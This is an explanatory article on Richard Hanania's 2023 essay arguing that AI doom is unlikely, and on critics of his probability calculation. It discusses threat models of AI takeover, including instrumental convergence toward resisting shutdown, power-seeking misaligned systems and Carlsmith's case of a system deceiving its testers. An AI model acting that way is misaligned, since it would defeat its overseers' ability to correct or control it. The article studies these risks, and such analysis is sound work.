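# Richard Hanania's "AI Doomerism as Science Fiction": the argument and its critics

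## What the essay says and where it came from

*AI Doomerism as Science Fiction* is an essay that the American political writer Richard Hanania published in 2023 in his Substack newsletter. He argues in it that people who expect artificial intelligence to destroy humanity are probably wrong, and he gets there without settling any of the technical disputes between them and their critics. Many separate objections stand against their view, he reasons, and a single sound one is enough to defeat it. Hanania is president of the Center for the Study of Partisanship and Ideology, as Liron Shapira, in *Richard Hanania vs. Liron Shapira*, introduces him to a podcast audience. His academic background is in law, political science and international relations. On AI he described himself as a "complete novice" in an earlier article, *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*

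AI doom means that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity, and P(doom) is a person's estimate of its probability. Hanania calls those who think it likely "doomers". A more neutral term, AI-risk writers, covers anyone who argues that AI doom is a serious possibility. Most of them are thinking of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Their main worry is alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.

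The usual illustration comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A paperclip company builds a machine that is smarter than people and can make itself smarter still, then tells it to maximise the number of paperclips. The executives wanted a more efficient factory, but the machine takes the goal literally and kills everyone, without hatred, because their atoms could become paperclips. Hanania retells the story and draws two points from it. The first is that people are unlikely to foresee every way a superintelligence might interpret their instructions. The second is that almost any goal would give such a machine reason to prevent its own shutdown and gain control of resources, which AI-risk writers call instrumental convergence.

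### The setting in early 2023

Hanania first read Bostrom and other AI-risk writers around 2017. He recalls in the paperclip article that their arguments seemed plausible and that he spent perhaps a few weeks obsessed and full of dread. He then went back to his life, still suspecting that humanity did not have much of a future. In the months before he wrote the article, he returned to the subject and read the sceptics too.

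The article had appeared by February 2023, when *Richard Hanania on AGI risk*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, recommended it and largely agreed with it. Hanania argued that intelligence brings sharply diminishing returns, because most problems are either too easy or too hard for extra intelligence to make much difference. He called his confidence in this "pretty low" and asked readers to tell him where he had gone wrong. He also said it was only the first of his doubts about AI doom and that he hoped to write about others.

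Around the same time, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI-risk writer who had been warning about superintelligence for about two decades, appeared on the podcast *Bankless*. Hanania took his message to be that everyone is going to die soon. The message startled him, though he found its delivery charming. He then learned that Yudkowsky had been arguing about this for about fifteen years with the economist Robin Hanson, whose judgement he trusted. He tried to get both men onto his own podcast, but only Hanson came. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, the interview Hanania published in March 2023, Hanson puts the probability that a fast AI takeoff ends the world below 1 percent. In a fast takeoff, one system improves so quickly that it overpowers everyone else before they can react.

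Hanania seems to have drawn on two exchanges in that interview for the essay. He laid out the case for doom in three steps: intelligence lies on a scale that runs from bacteria past Einstein, a lesser intelligence cannot foresee what a greater one will do, and a sufficiently intelligent machine can keep improving itself. He said that smart people find each step solid, and asked Hanson which was weakest. By the time he wrote the essay, he no longer needed an answer, because he now argued that the case fails if any step is wrong, even if nobody knows which one.

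Hanson had begun by describing how small groups come to hold unusual views. Insiders develop a detailed discussion with its own terms and meetings, while outsiders keep asking whether the view is plausible at all. In Hanson's reading of history, growth has come from many small innovations, and no single venture has suddenly outgrown the rest of the world. Anyone who predicts such an event therefore starts from a low probability and has to argue for a higher one. The last paragraph of Hanania's essay has much in common with Hanson's argument.

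The diminishing-returns article also led to an email discussion with the psychologist Steven Pinker, another sceptic about AI doom, which Hanania published soon after the Hanson interview. He said in it that talking to Pinker and Hanson had shifted his views quite a bit. He had known both men before he started looking into the question. He therefore heard the sceptical case in long conversations with people he already admired, while he learned the case for doom mostly from reading and a podcast. He seems to have been aware of the imbalance, because he ended his introduction to the Hanson interview by promising to keep looking for doomers who might change his mind.

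Hanania used all of this in the essay. Diminishing returns is the first objection on its list, a remark by Pinker supports the third, and the eighth refers to Hanson's criticism of "betterness", the idea that intelligence is one all-purpose quality that a machine could have more of. The reference to Hanson also helps date the essay, since Hanania discovered Hanson's writings on AI only shortly before the March interview.

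Estimates of P(doom) were then very far apart, even among people who took the danger seriously. The blogger Scott Alexander collected some of them on 13 March 2023 in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, on Astral Codex Ten:

| Whose estimate, as of March 2023 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | 2% |
| Will MacAskill, philosopher | 3% |
| Median machine-learning researcher in a survey by Katja Grace | 5–10% |
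| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 10–20% |
| Average person working on alignment | about 30% |
| Scott Alexander himself | about 33% |
| Eli Lifland, forecaster | 35% |
| Holden Karnofsky, on a somewhat related question | 50% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 90% |

Alexander warned that the list makes Yudkowsky's view look rarer than it was. Other people also put the chance of doom above 50 percent, but Alexander could not think of any who were well known and had given a number in public. Hanania's essay arrives at a 12 percent chance that humanity ends, which is within Christiano's range and several times higher than the figures for Aaronson and MacAskill, whom Alexander counted among the worried. Hanania is therefore disagreeing with people who think doom is more likely than not, and on this list only Yudkowsky clearly does.

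Those numbers are from 2023. P(doom) became widely debated in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories, in a post, of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, Fortune (2026) reported. He also said the company does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Christiano had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe, but he now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

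These statements are hard to compare with the older list because Hubinger's figure has a ten-year limit, Alexander's list has no common deadline, and Christiano's new warning, as Semafor quotes it, has no number. In *We’re all going to die?*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) raises a more basic objection. There are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, so the percentages express subjective confidence, and treating them like lottery odds makes them seem more precise than they are. This objection applies to Hanania's percentages as well as Hubinger's.

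### The essay in its own order

Hanania opens by admitting that he has always found the doomers' arguments "somewhat compelling" but has also always felt that they were wrong. He concedes that this feeling may be motivated reasoning, because if they were right he would have to give up the subjects he enjoys and spend his time on what he calls a narrow technical issue. He disputes the claim that AI has a good chance of killing everyone because its utility function, the measure of success that it tries to maximise, will not match human values. The essay does not discuss people who deliberately misuse AI or governments that fight over it.

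Hanania then makes his main claim, that sceptics need to be right about only one of their arguments, whichever it is, "and the whole thing falls apart." He says he had never seen anyone put it this way. Someone who finds each objection unconvincing on its own could therefore still have good reason to reject the conclusion that the objections all oppose. The subtitle gives the same advice, to judge the sceptics by the totality of their arguments and not by the average quality of each.

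He applies this to eight views that do not sound crazy to him, ranging from the claim that alignment will prove trivial to the claim that AI research will stall for good. He gives each a probability between 10 and 35 percent. He admits that he made the numbers up, and says that nobody seems able to judge these arguments well, given how strongly smart people disagree about nearly all of them. Combined, the eight yield an 88 percent chance that the doomers are wrong. He acknowledges that some of his objections overlap, but says he could have split them further more easily than he could have merged them. After also discounting for the possibility that nobody could prevent the disaster, he arrives at a 4 percent chance that AI is an existential threat that people can do something about.

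Hanania writes that he has long had a similar problem with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a universe with so many stars has shown no sign of other civilisations, and with the supposed solution that UFOs have visited Earth. A believer in the visits has to accept at least five things together: superintelligent aliens exist; they want to come here; the laws of physics allow the journey, which Hanania imagines as starting beyond the observable universe; they consider the trip worthwhile; and, although they are capable enough to make it, they are so careless that they keep getting caught, yet never in a way that produces solid proof. If any of these is false, the visits did not happen. The essay's main claim has the same structure, but there Hanania lists the sceptic's objections instead of what the believer must accept.

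The example is loose as a chain of probabilities. The third condition is far stricter than a believer needs, since visitors could come from our own galaxy. The second and fourth overlap, because what aliens want to do presumably depends on how hard it is for them. The fifth condition is the most persuasive, as Hanania half admits when he says he finds it the funniest, but its force comes from evidence. Blurry photographs and firsthand testimony are about what one would expect to see if no aliens had ever come, and that would count against the visits even if the other four conditions were certain. AI doom is a prediction, with no similar record of doubtful sightings to count against it, so the strongest part of the argument against alien visits does not apply to it.

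Hanania's treatment of the Fermi paradox is harder to reconcile with the rest of the essay. He knows the standard reply, that the paradox does not depend on any particular civilisation because, among so many, at least one should be willing and able to make itself known. This does not persuade him, because any aliens must be very far away and countless things can go wrong before they or their messages arrive. But his own argument against the doomers also relies on at least one out of many succeeding. He rejects this reasoning for aliens partly because distance is an obstacle for all of them, and adding candidates helps less than it seems to when they all face the same obstacle. One could ask whether a single fact about AI might likewise defeat several of his eight objections.

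Hanania says a four percent chance of doom is high enough that some people should work on the problem, and he is glad that they do. He objects to treating doom as obvious based on a few maxims, such as that intelligent beings seek control over resources. He also thinks alarm could lead frightened politicians to hold back a technology that he expects to benefit humanity enormously, and he cites nuclear power as a precedent. He applauds doomers who take programming jobs and look for technical fixes, but does not want them to lobby for government control of the industry.

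Science fiction appears only in the last paragraph. Hanania writes that anyone who tells an elaborate story has to show that it is plausible, and that people can dismiss most science fiction as a forecast without saying exactly where each book goes wrong. He thinks stories about alien intelligences, whether machines or creatures from other planets, deserve the same scepticism.

Hanania's main argument is about how objections accumulate, and it takes up most of the text before he turns to aliens. Because of the title, readers can easily mistake the comparison to science fiction for the whole essay and think he rejects AI doom as a fiction-like chain of speculation. The two ideas are also separable. A reader might accept that weak objections add up and still deny that AI doom resembles a novel, or might agree that the doomers carry the burden of proof while thinking the 88 percent figure worthless.

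### Hanania on AI since then

Hanania argued the question again in a debate with Shapira, which Metacast's podcast directory entry, *Richard Hanania vs. Liron Shapira* (2025), lists as released on 28 June 2025. None of the twelve posts he published between 14 August and 3 September 2026 has AI doom in its title. One predicts that the movement against data centres will lose, and another, *The Case for UFOs Is Weaker Than Ever*, returns to the essay's other subject. The titles don't show whether his odds of AI doom have changed since 2023, and all twelve posts came out before the September uproar over Coxon's resignation.

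## The probability calculation and whether it works

Hanania's 88 percent comes from a textbook formula for the chance that at least one of several claims is true. Suppose there are n objections to AI doom, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ. Suppose also that they are independent, which means that learning whether one is true would not change the probability of any other. Then:

P(at least one objection holds) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

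Each bracketed term is the chance that one objection fails. The product of these terms is the chance that all of them fail, and the remainder is the chance that at least one holds. Hanania first applies the formula to a hypothetical case of ten objections, each with a 20 percent chance of being true. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 10.7 percent, so the chance that at least one holds is about 89 percent.

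He then does the same with his own eight objections:

| Objection | Chance it is true | Chance that it and all earlier ones fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intelligence has massive diminishing returns | 25% | 75.0% |
| 2. Alignment turns out to be fairly trivial | 30% | 52.5% |
| 3. AI seeks power only if someone programs it to | 25% | 39.4% |
| 4. AI will simply be benevolent | 10% | 35.4% |
| 5. AI finds it useful to negotiate with people and keep them around | 10% | 31.9% |
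| 6. Several AIs check and balance one another | 10% | 28.7% |
| 7. AI research stagnates indefinitely | 35% | 18.7% |
| 8. People are fundamentally mistaken about what intelligence is | 35% | 12.1% |

The last figure, 12.1 percent, is Hanania's P(doom). He expects that arguments he has not thought of would lower it. Under the formula, each new independent objection with a 10 percent chance of being right removes a tenth of the remaining probability, so five more would lower it to about 7 percent.

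Hanania's 4 percent is the chance of a doom that people could prevent, which he derives from a 12 percent chance of doom overall. He gives a 40 percent chance that nobody could do anything about an AI that was going to end humanity, and a 40 percent chance that politics would block a solution even if one existed. Multiplying 0.12 × 0.6 × 0.6 gives about 0.04. The 12 percent is therefore the figure to compare with other forecasters' estimates. On his numbers, nearly two-thirds of that risk is beyond anyone's power to remove.

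### Overlapping objections

The formula is correct, so any mistake must be in the numbers or the assumptions behind them. Hanania himself doubts that his objections are independent. He asks whether objection 3 is just a subset of 2, and he finds 1 and 8 conceptually close. If objection 3 can be true only when 2 is also true, it adds nothing to the total, and the same goes for 1 if it can be true only when 8 is. Without objections 1 and 3, the chance that all the others fail is about 22 percent. Complete overlap in both pairs would therefore nearly double his P(doom).

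Objections that look different can also depend on the same underlying fact. Suppose a coin toss decides whether AI is a hard case or an easy one. Each objection is half as likely to be true as Hanania thinks in the hard case, and one and a half times as likely in the easy case. Each objection keeps its original probability on average, and the objections are independent within each case. But the chance that all eight fail is now 38 percent in the hard case and 3 percent in the easy one, an average of just over 20 percent. The total has risen from 12 percent only because the objections now tend to succeed or fail together. One such underlying fact might be how reliably training gives an AI the goals its makers wanted, since that would affect objections 2, 3 and 4.

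Without an assumption about how the objections depend on each other, Hanania's eight probabilities only show that the chance of all the objections failing is between 0 and 65 percent. It can't be higher than 65 percent because his most probable objections, 7 and 8, each have a 35 percent chance of being true. It would reach 65 percent if 7 and 8 were always true together and the other six were true only when they were. It could be 0 because the eight probabilities add up to 180 percent. If the objections overlapped as little as possible, at least one would be true in every possible future, and doom could never occur. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range shows how much the 12 percent figure depends on independence, which Hanania assumes without arguing for it.

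Hanania says the case for doom would look weaker if he listed every way of solving alignment and gave each a probability. But dividing an objection into parts should not make it more probable. He gives a 30 percent chance that alignment is trivial. If there were five independent ways for it to be trivial, each would need a probability of about 7 percent to keep that total. Giving each one 20 percent, because that sounds modest, would raise the total to 67 percent without any new evidence about alignment.

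### Objections that are true but not sufficient

The formula also assumes that any one objection, if true, is enough to rule out doom. Hanania's wording of objection 6 casts doubt on this, since he says that rival AIs checking one another could create dangers for humanity as well as opportunities. A commenter under the essay argued more broadly that even if people can control their AI systems, they may hand over more and more decisions to machines they do not understand, and lose the ability to earn a living. Objection 2, that alignment is easy, could then be true and most people could still end up disempowered. This matters less for Hanania, who is mainly concerned with AI killing everyone, than for those who count permanent disempowerment as doom.

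If each of the eight objections, when true, prevents doom only 80 percent of the time, and these chances are also independent, P(doom) rises from 12 to about 20 percent. Objection 1, for example, then contributes 0.8 × 25, or 20 percent, instead of 25. If each true objection prevents doom only half the time, P(doom) is 38 percent. Using the 80 percent assumption and removing objections 1 and 3 gives about 31 percent, close to Scott Alexander's estimate in March 2023.

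These changes all raise the number, but correcting another error would lower it. Multiplying the failure probabilities together gives the chance that all eight objections are false, which Hanania treats as the chance that humanity ends. Doom might still not happen for a reason that isn't on his list, so one of his defenders in the comments described the result as an upper limit on P(doom). That is right only if each objection, if true, would be enough on its own to prevent doom. Otherwise, the result is neither an upper nor a lower limit.

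### The same method in reverse

Several commenters objected that Hanania's method works equally well for the other side. Someone could list many ways for AI to kill everyone, give each a probability, and point out that only one of them has to happen. Ten independent routes to doom, each with a 20 percent probability, would give an 89 percent chance of doom by the same arithmetic Hanania used to get an 89 percent chance of safety. One commenter, who thought the problem was more like a hydra than a rickety tower of assumptions, began such a list: people may be unable to steer AI towards any goal, they may choose bad goals or misuse it, and competition may favour AIs that put their resources into replicating.

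A defender of Hanania replied that the list of objections and the list of ways humanity could die are not symmetrical. Several objections can be true at once, so their probabilities can add up to more than 100 percent, and adding more of them pushes the risk towards zero. The ways of dying exclude one another because humanity can be wiped out only once, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100 percent, and a longer list only divides the same risk among more causes. The defender gave the example of a brick, which can kill someone in endless ways, though death by brick remains unlikely.

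Another commenter answered that doom becomes practically certain if AI has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone in 2040 and again in each year after that. The defender replied that this assumes its conclusion. Surviving many dangerous years would be a reason to lower the estimated risk for the next one, just as a long run of tails is a reason to suspect that a coin that might not be fair rarely lands heads.

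The asymmetry depends mostly on wording. "AI kills everyone with a virus" excludes every other way of dying, but "an AI virus would kill everyone if nothing else did first" does not, and several dangers of that second kind can exist together, just as several objections can be true together. The probabilities of doom and survival must add up to 100 percent, so anyone who gets an 88 percent chance of safety from one list and an 89 percent chance of doom from another has made a mistake in at least one list, and the formula cannot be used to tell which. One reply in the thread tried to settle the question by pointing out that no earlier technology has killed everyone. That may be a good argument, but it relies on history and does not depend on the number of objections.

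The defender's point about the coin also counts against Hanania. If seven of his objections turned out to be false, that would be a reason to think AI is more dangerous than he supposed, and to expect the eighth to be false too.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some commenters said that Hanania had committed the multiple-stage fallacy, a forecasting mistake that Yudkowsky had named years earlier. Yudkowsky's example was an August 2015 article by the election forecaster Nate Silver about Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive, which *Multiple stage fallacy* gives as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. In the passage that Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reproduces, Silver gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each stage. Multiplying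 the six chances gives 1.6 percent, which he rounded to 2.

By the time Yudkowsky criticised the estimate in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's numbers implied that he had a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent. Yudkowsky found three faults in this kind of forecast. The first is that people estimate each stage based on the world today, when they should assume the candidate has already passed every earlier stage. If Trump had won the early states, he was a much stronger candidate than Silver had believed in August, so his later chances should have been higher too. Yudkowsky thinks people make this mistake even when they know the rule, because an imagined surprise changes their minds less than a real one.

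The second fault is that some stages may be optional. Trump won so many delegates that the convention fight in Silver's sixth stage never took place. The third is that people avoid giving probabilities near 0 or 100 percent, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look improbable, which tempts a sceptic who wants a low number to keep adding them.

Silver came to think that his 2 percent forecast for Trump had been unreasonable, though one surprising result does not prove that it was. MetaFilter's *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes him saying in May 2016 that 2 or 5 percent was too low and that 10 or 15 percent would have been entirely appropriate. Even at those higher figures, Trump would have been unlikely to win.

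Hanania's list becomes a chain of stages if the failure of each objection counts as a stage. On his account, doom requires all eight objections to fail, and he gives each failure a probability between 65 and 90 percent. His objections overlap, which is a version of Yudkowsky's first fault. An objection that is true but does not prevent doom is an optional stage. The third fault may be the most serious, because Hanania made up his numbers and they are all moderate. Someone who gives each objection just a 10 percent chance of succeeding gets a P(doom) of 43 percent from the formula. To reach Yudkowsky's 90 percent or more, the average chance would have to be about 1.3 percent or less.

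This last calculation also helps Hanania. Anyone who is nearly certain of doom must also be nearly certain that every sufficient objection is wrong, and Hanania can fairly ask where that confidence comes from. Yudkowsky's criticism allows for such confidence but gives no evidence for it.

Yudkowsky advises people never to reason in this way. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that goes too far, and he jokingly calls the overreaction the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy". Multiplying probabilities is perfectly valid if each one takes the earlier steps into account:

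P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

This equation, the chain rule, is true whether or not the steps are independent. Byrnes agrees that forecasters often go wrong by treating optional steps as required, or by not fully assuming that the earlier steps have happened when estimating later ones. He thinks people should look for those errors instead of dismissing an argument because it has stages.

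Byrnes seems right about this. Hanania could repair the calculation without assuming independence by making each percentage the chance that an objection is true given that all the previous ones are false, but there is no sign that he meant them that way. If greater intelligence had turned out to bring large advantages and AI research had not stalled, objection 8, that people are mistaken about intelligence, would seem less likely than the original 35 percent. If it fell to 15 percent, P(doom) would rise from 12 to 16 percent. If objection 3 also fell from 25 to 10 percent once alignment had proved hard, P(doom) would be 19 percent.

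### Other estimates made in stages

The direct replies to Hanania's calculation come from the commenters. Shapira's debate with him in June 2025 had a separate segment for each of the eight objections except the one about research stagnating. Taking the objections one at a time is a reasonable way to test the numbers. Other people have made or criticised multi-stage estimates of AI risk without responding to Hanania, and their work is relevant only to his method.

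The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used a chain of conditional premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The premises are that it becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; that there are strong incentives to build them; that aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive; that some misaligned agents seek power in harmful ways; that this power-seeking grows until humanity is disempowered; and that this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith first put the probability of the whole chain at about 5 percent by 2070, then raised it to more than 10 percent in May 2022. He regards such figures as lower bounds, since a catastrophe could also happen in ways his premises leave out.

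His discussion of deployment shows what conditioning involves. He assumes that a system is misaligned and would seek power if released, then asks why anyone would release it. He answers that an obviously useless or disobedient system would probably stay in the laboratory. The dangerous system is one that performs well in tests, perhaps because it is deceiving the testers, and whose makers are under pressure from competitors. As more groups become able to build such systems, at least one is more likely to be careless. Someone who estimated the chance of deployment without first assuming misalignment might picture an ordinary product, and would learn little about whether a misaligned system would be released.

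*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) has a structure much closer to Hanania's. It starts with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each "survival story" is a way one of the premises could fail. Technical barriers might stop AI from becoming powerful enough, or people might ban the research. Powerful systems might lack goals that would lead them to destroy humanity, or people might manage to detect and disable the ones that have them. The paper uses these four stories to make rough estimates of P(doom), much as Hanania uses eight objections, but its stories come from a single argument and overlap less obviously.

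Even this tidier list has problems with dependence. A person with no idea about any of the four might give each a 50 percent chance and conclude that P(doom) is about 6 percent. In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the survival-story argument, Grossi (2025) argues that this person's figure should be higher because of how the layers of protection relate to one another. There is also a reason to lower it, since the list may omit some ways to survive, such as several superhuman AIs holding one another in check, which is Hanania's sixth objection.

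The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog estimated the risk in five steps in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He gives a 10 percent chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents, a 70 percent chance that something like current training is enough to align them, and a 70 percent chance that researchers solve alignment if it is not. If all that fails, he gives a 60 percent chance that a near-disaster leads people to shut the technology down, and a 20 percent chance that AI would be unable to kill or disempower everyone. The chance that all five protections fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 percent. Unlike Hanania, he says explicitly that each number assumes the earlier protections have failed.

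Max Harms, an alignment researcher, replied that saying so is not enough. In the third step, Bentham's Bulldog finds hope in directing an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards the behaviour its trainers want. But the third step matters only if that kind of training has failed in the second. Harms also doubts that the two steps are separate, since together they amount to a 91 percent chance of solving alignment one way or another. If failure in the second step cut the chance of success in the third from 70 to 40 percent, the final estimate would double to 5.2 percent. Harms adds that the list leaves out other routes to disaster, including misuse and a gradual loss of human control. Bentham's Bulldog counts some of these separately and puts their probability at about 8 percent.

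Harms gives another example of how a reasonable-sounding number can mislead when repeated. Someone who thinks 99 percent sounds cautious, and so gives humanity that chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, ends up with a 63 percent chance that it kills everyone. In this case, choosing a comfortable number for every stage makes doom look likely.

In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025), Liam Robins, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, began with 11 claims that Shapira calls the "Doom Train", on the principle that anyone who rejects AI doom must accept at least one of them. From these claims he got a 30.6 percent probability of doom. He then multiplied this by 0.75, 0.2 and 0.6 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, expert forecasters saw little danger, and AI developers and governments did not seem alarmed. Within two weeks he had changed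 the number in the post's title to 3.38 percent, which corresponds to a starting figure of 37.5 percent. Shapira reports in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* that Robins's estimate then rose from 3 to 8 percent during their conversation.

Robins called his three multipliers Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor should multiply the odds of an event, and he applied his to the probability. Applied to the odds, they would have lowered 37.5 percent to about 5.1 percent instead of 3.4. A year later, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) decided the whole adjustment had been a mistake. He dropped two of the three considerations and instead averaged his own estimate with that of the expert forecasters, weighting theirs at 60 percent. The figure he derived from the 11 claims rose only from 37.5 to 42.2 percent, while his final P(doom) rose about fivefold.

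## The eight objections and the evidence on each

All these estimates are only as good as the probabilities that go into them, and Hanania explains each of his in no more than a few sentences. His critics have discussed them at greater length. One commenter under the essay answered all eight objections in order. Shapira and Hanania discussed the list for about 43 minutes in their debate. They had already spent 22 minutes, the longest segment, on progress in AI capabilities, which bears on the stagnation objection, and a few minutes on why AI was not yet a top blogger.

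In autumn 2026, Alexander and Pinker argued over several of the same claims. Alexander, angry about Pinker's social media posts on AI risk, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he thinks such debates reward clever put-downs, but he stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip machine. Alexander replied in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and Pinker answered in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

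Alexander and Pinker are closer on policy than their tone suggests. Robbins (2026) notes in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, that both men consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. However, Alexander sees a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours as the alternative if alignment research falls short. Robbins also quotes Pinker dismissing Alexander's estimate of a 25 to 30 percent chance of doom as "moods with decimal points". That criticism applies at least as well to Hanania's percentages.

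### Limits on intelligence

Objection 7, that AI research will stagnate indefinitely, perhaps because it runs out of training data, is the easiest to check against events. Hanania gives it a 35 percent chance of being right. In 2023 even some of his critics thought it was his best objection. One commenter said that doomers would have a ready answer to all the others. Another thought objection 7 was 98.5 percent likely to be right and accepted Hanania's conclusion only because of it.

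The commenter who answered the whole list replied that developers can generate synthetic data and train models by reinforcement learning, which needs no human writing. The commenter also offered to bet on any problem that Hanania gave at least a 35 percent chance of remaining unsolved after ten years, provided that regulation did not halt progress.

Progress since then has supported the commenter's view. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a capabilities index. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, the group reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. The change has been more abrupt in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong writer djbinder (2026) ranked open problems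 by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than that between 1992 and 2025.

Progress could still stall, and Alexander accepts that it will level off eventually. He argues that nobody has a compelling reason to expect this at any particular level, including just below human ability. For objection 7 to prevent doom, research has to stop before AI becomes dangerous, and each advance leaves less room for that. This 35 percent is the hardest of the eight numbers to defend today.

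Pinker's record shows how natural it once seemed to expect AI progress to stall. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, could not reliably say how many trophies were on a table that held two before someone added another. In 2022 Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes. "Perhaps, though I doubt it," Pinker answered, because he thought enormous training sets could at best compensate for the lack of a model of the world. GPT-4 answered the trophy question correctly, and Alexander reports that an unreleased OpenAI model has now solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. He counts Pinker's 2022 answer as a failed prediction. That is fair, although Pinker had hedged and had added that success would not show that such models were approaching general intelligence.

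Objection 1, at 25 percent, is that even if AI became far more intelligent than people, it wouldn't gain much of an advantage. Hanania argued in an earlier article that most problems are either too easy or too hard for the extra intelligence to matter. The commenter found it odd that returns to intelligence should run out at the human level, which is only the first point in evolution at which a creature was intelligent enough to ask whether they do. A machine might not even need to be more intelligent than people. If the best human experts find a couple of unknown software flaws a year and an equally able machine finds a couple an hour, the machine has a huge advantage from speed alone.

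*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to extinction risk, uses the board game Go to argue that human ability is not an upper limit. Within about a year, programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can practise by playing against itself. Much of mathematics can also be done by reasoning alone. The results of 2026 weaken Hanania's version of the objection because they show that a more capable system could solve many problems that were too hard for people. They are weaker evidence about fields where progress depends on slow experiments or on other people's cooperation.

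Pinker's best argument applies to those fields. He says an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can know about the world only what observation and experiment have revealed. A superintelligence trying to defeat every government would have to learn much that it could not work out by thinking. It is unclear how much this would slow it down, since it might run many experiments at once or find most of what it needs in existing records. Hanania's 25 percent is therefore still a judgment, although the reason he gave for it has become weaker.

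In objection 8, Hanania gives a 35 percent chance that people are fundamentally mistaken about intelligence. Perhaps there are only abilities in particular domains, and metaphors drawn from *g*, the general factor of intelligence, have misled everyone. Psychologists infer *g* because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, Hanania suggests that bad objections to *g* have encouraged its defenders to think of intelligence as something real that lies on one scale for people, animals and machines.

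He also refers readers to Hanson's blog post *The Betterness Explosion*, which parodies the idea of an intelligence explosion. In the parody, people work hard for small improvements only because nobody has found the right general theory of betterness. Whoever found it could use it to improve himself and then the theory, and before long he could improve his way to ruling the world. Hanson expects readers to find this silly, because "better" covers countless unrelated improvements and there is little reason to think one discovery lies behind them all. He thinks people who fear an intelligence explosion make a similar mistake.

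Alexander replies that his argument needs no theory of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, later models will be more intelligent still, and at some point they will exceed people. He adds that researchers have found something like *g* in rats, primates and birds. The AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills. The commenter under Hanania's essay had similarly argued that abstract mathematics was no use to our distant ancestors, so evolution cannot have given us a separate ability for it, and our ability must come from something more general.

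The pattern among AI models is weaker evidence for a single underlying ability than it looks. Newer models have usually had more computing power and more data of every kind, so they would probably improve at many things together even if the abilities were separate. Epoch's index cannot settle the matter, since anyone can average a set of test scores. But the doom argument requires only that machines become better than people at most of what matters for gaining power, and a broad improvement would be enough for that. Hanson may still be right that no one discovery will let a machine improve everything overnight, which would make a sudden takeover less likely without ruling out a gradual one. Still, 35 percent is now too high a probability that objection 8 defeats the whole case. If it and objection 7 each fell to 10 percent, Hanania's formula would put P(doom) at 23 percent instead of 12.

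### Easy alignment

Hanania gives his second objection a 30 percent chance of being right. He suggests that alignment may turn out to be a relatively trivial problem because people can just tell a language model to use common sense. If someone then asks it to "make me a ham sandwich", it won't turn that person into a ham sandwich. This is a good answer to the paperclip story as people often tell it, in which a machine is brilliant at everything except understanding what its owners meant. Current models understand such requests easily.

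The commenter replied that AI-risk writers worry about a machine's goals rather than its understanding. A machine may know exactly what people mean by a sandwich and not have the goal of making one, and nobody knows how to train a very capable system to reliably pursue the goals its makers chose. Telling a system to use common sense helps only if it already aims to follow instructions in the intended spirit. Bensinger and colleagues conclude from this that a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build one with anything like current methods.

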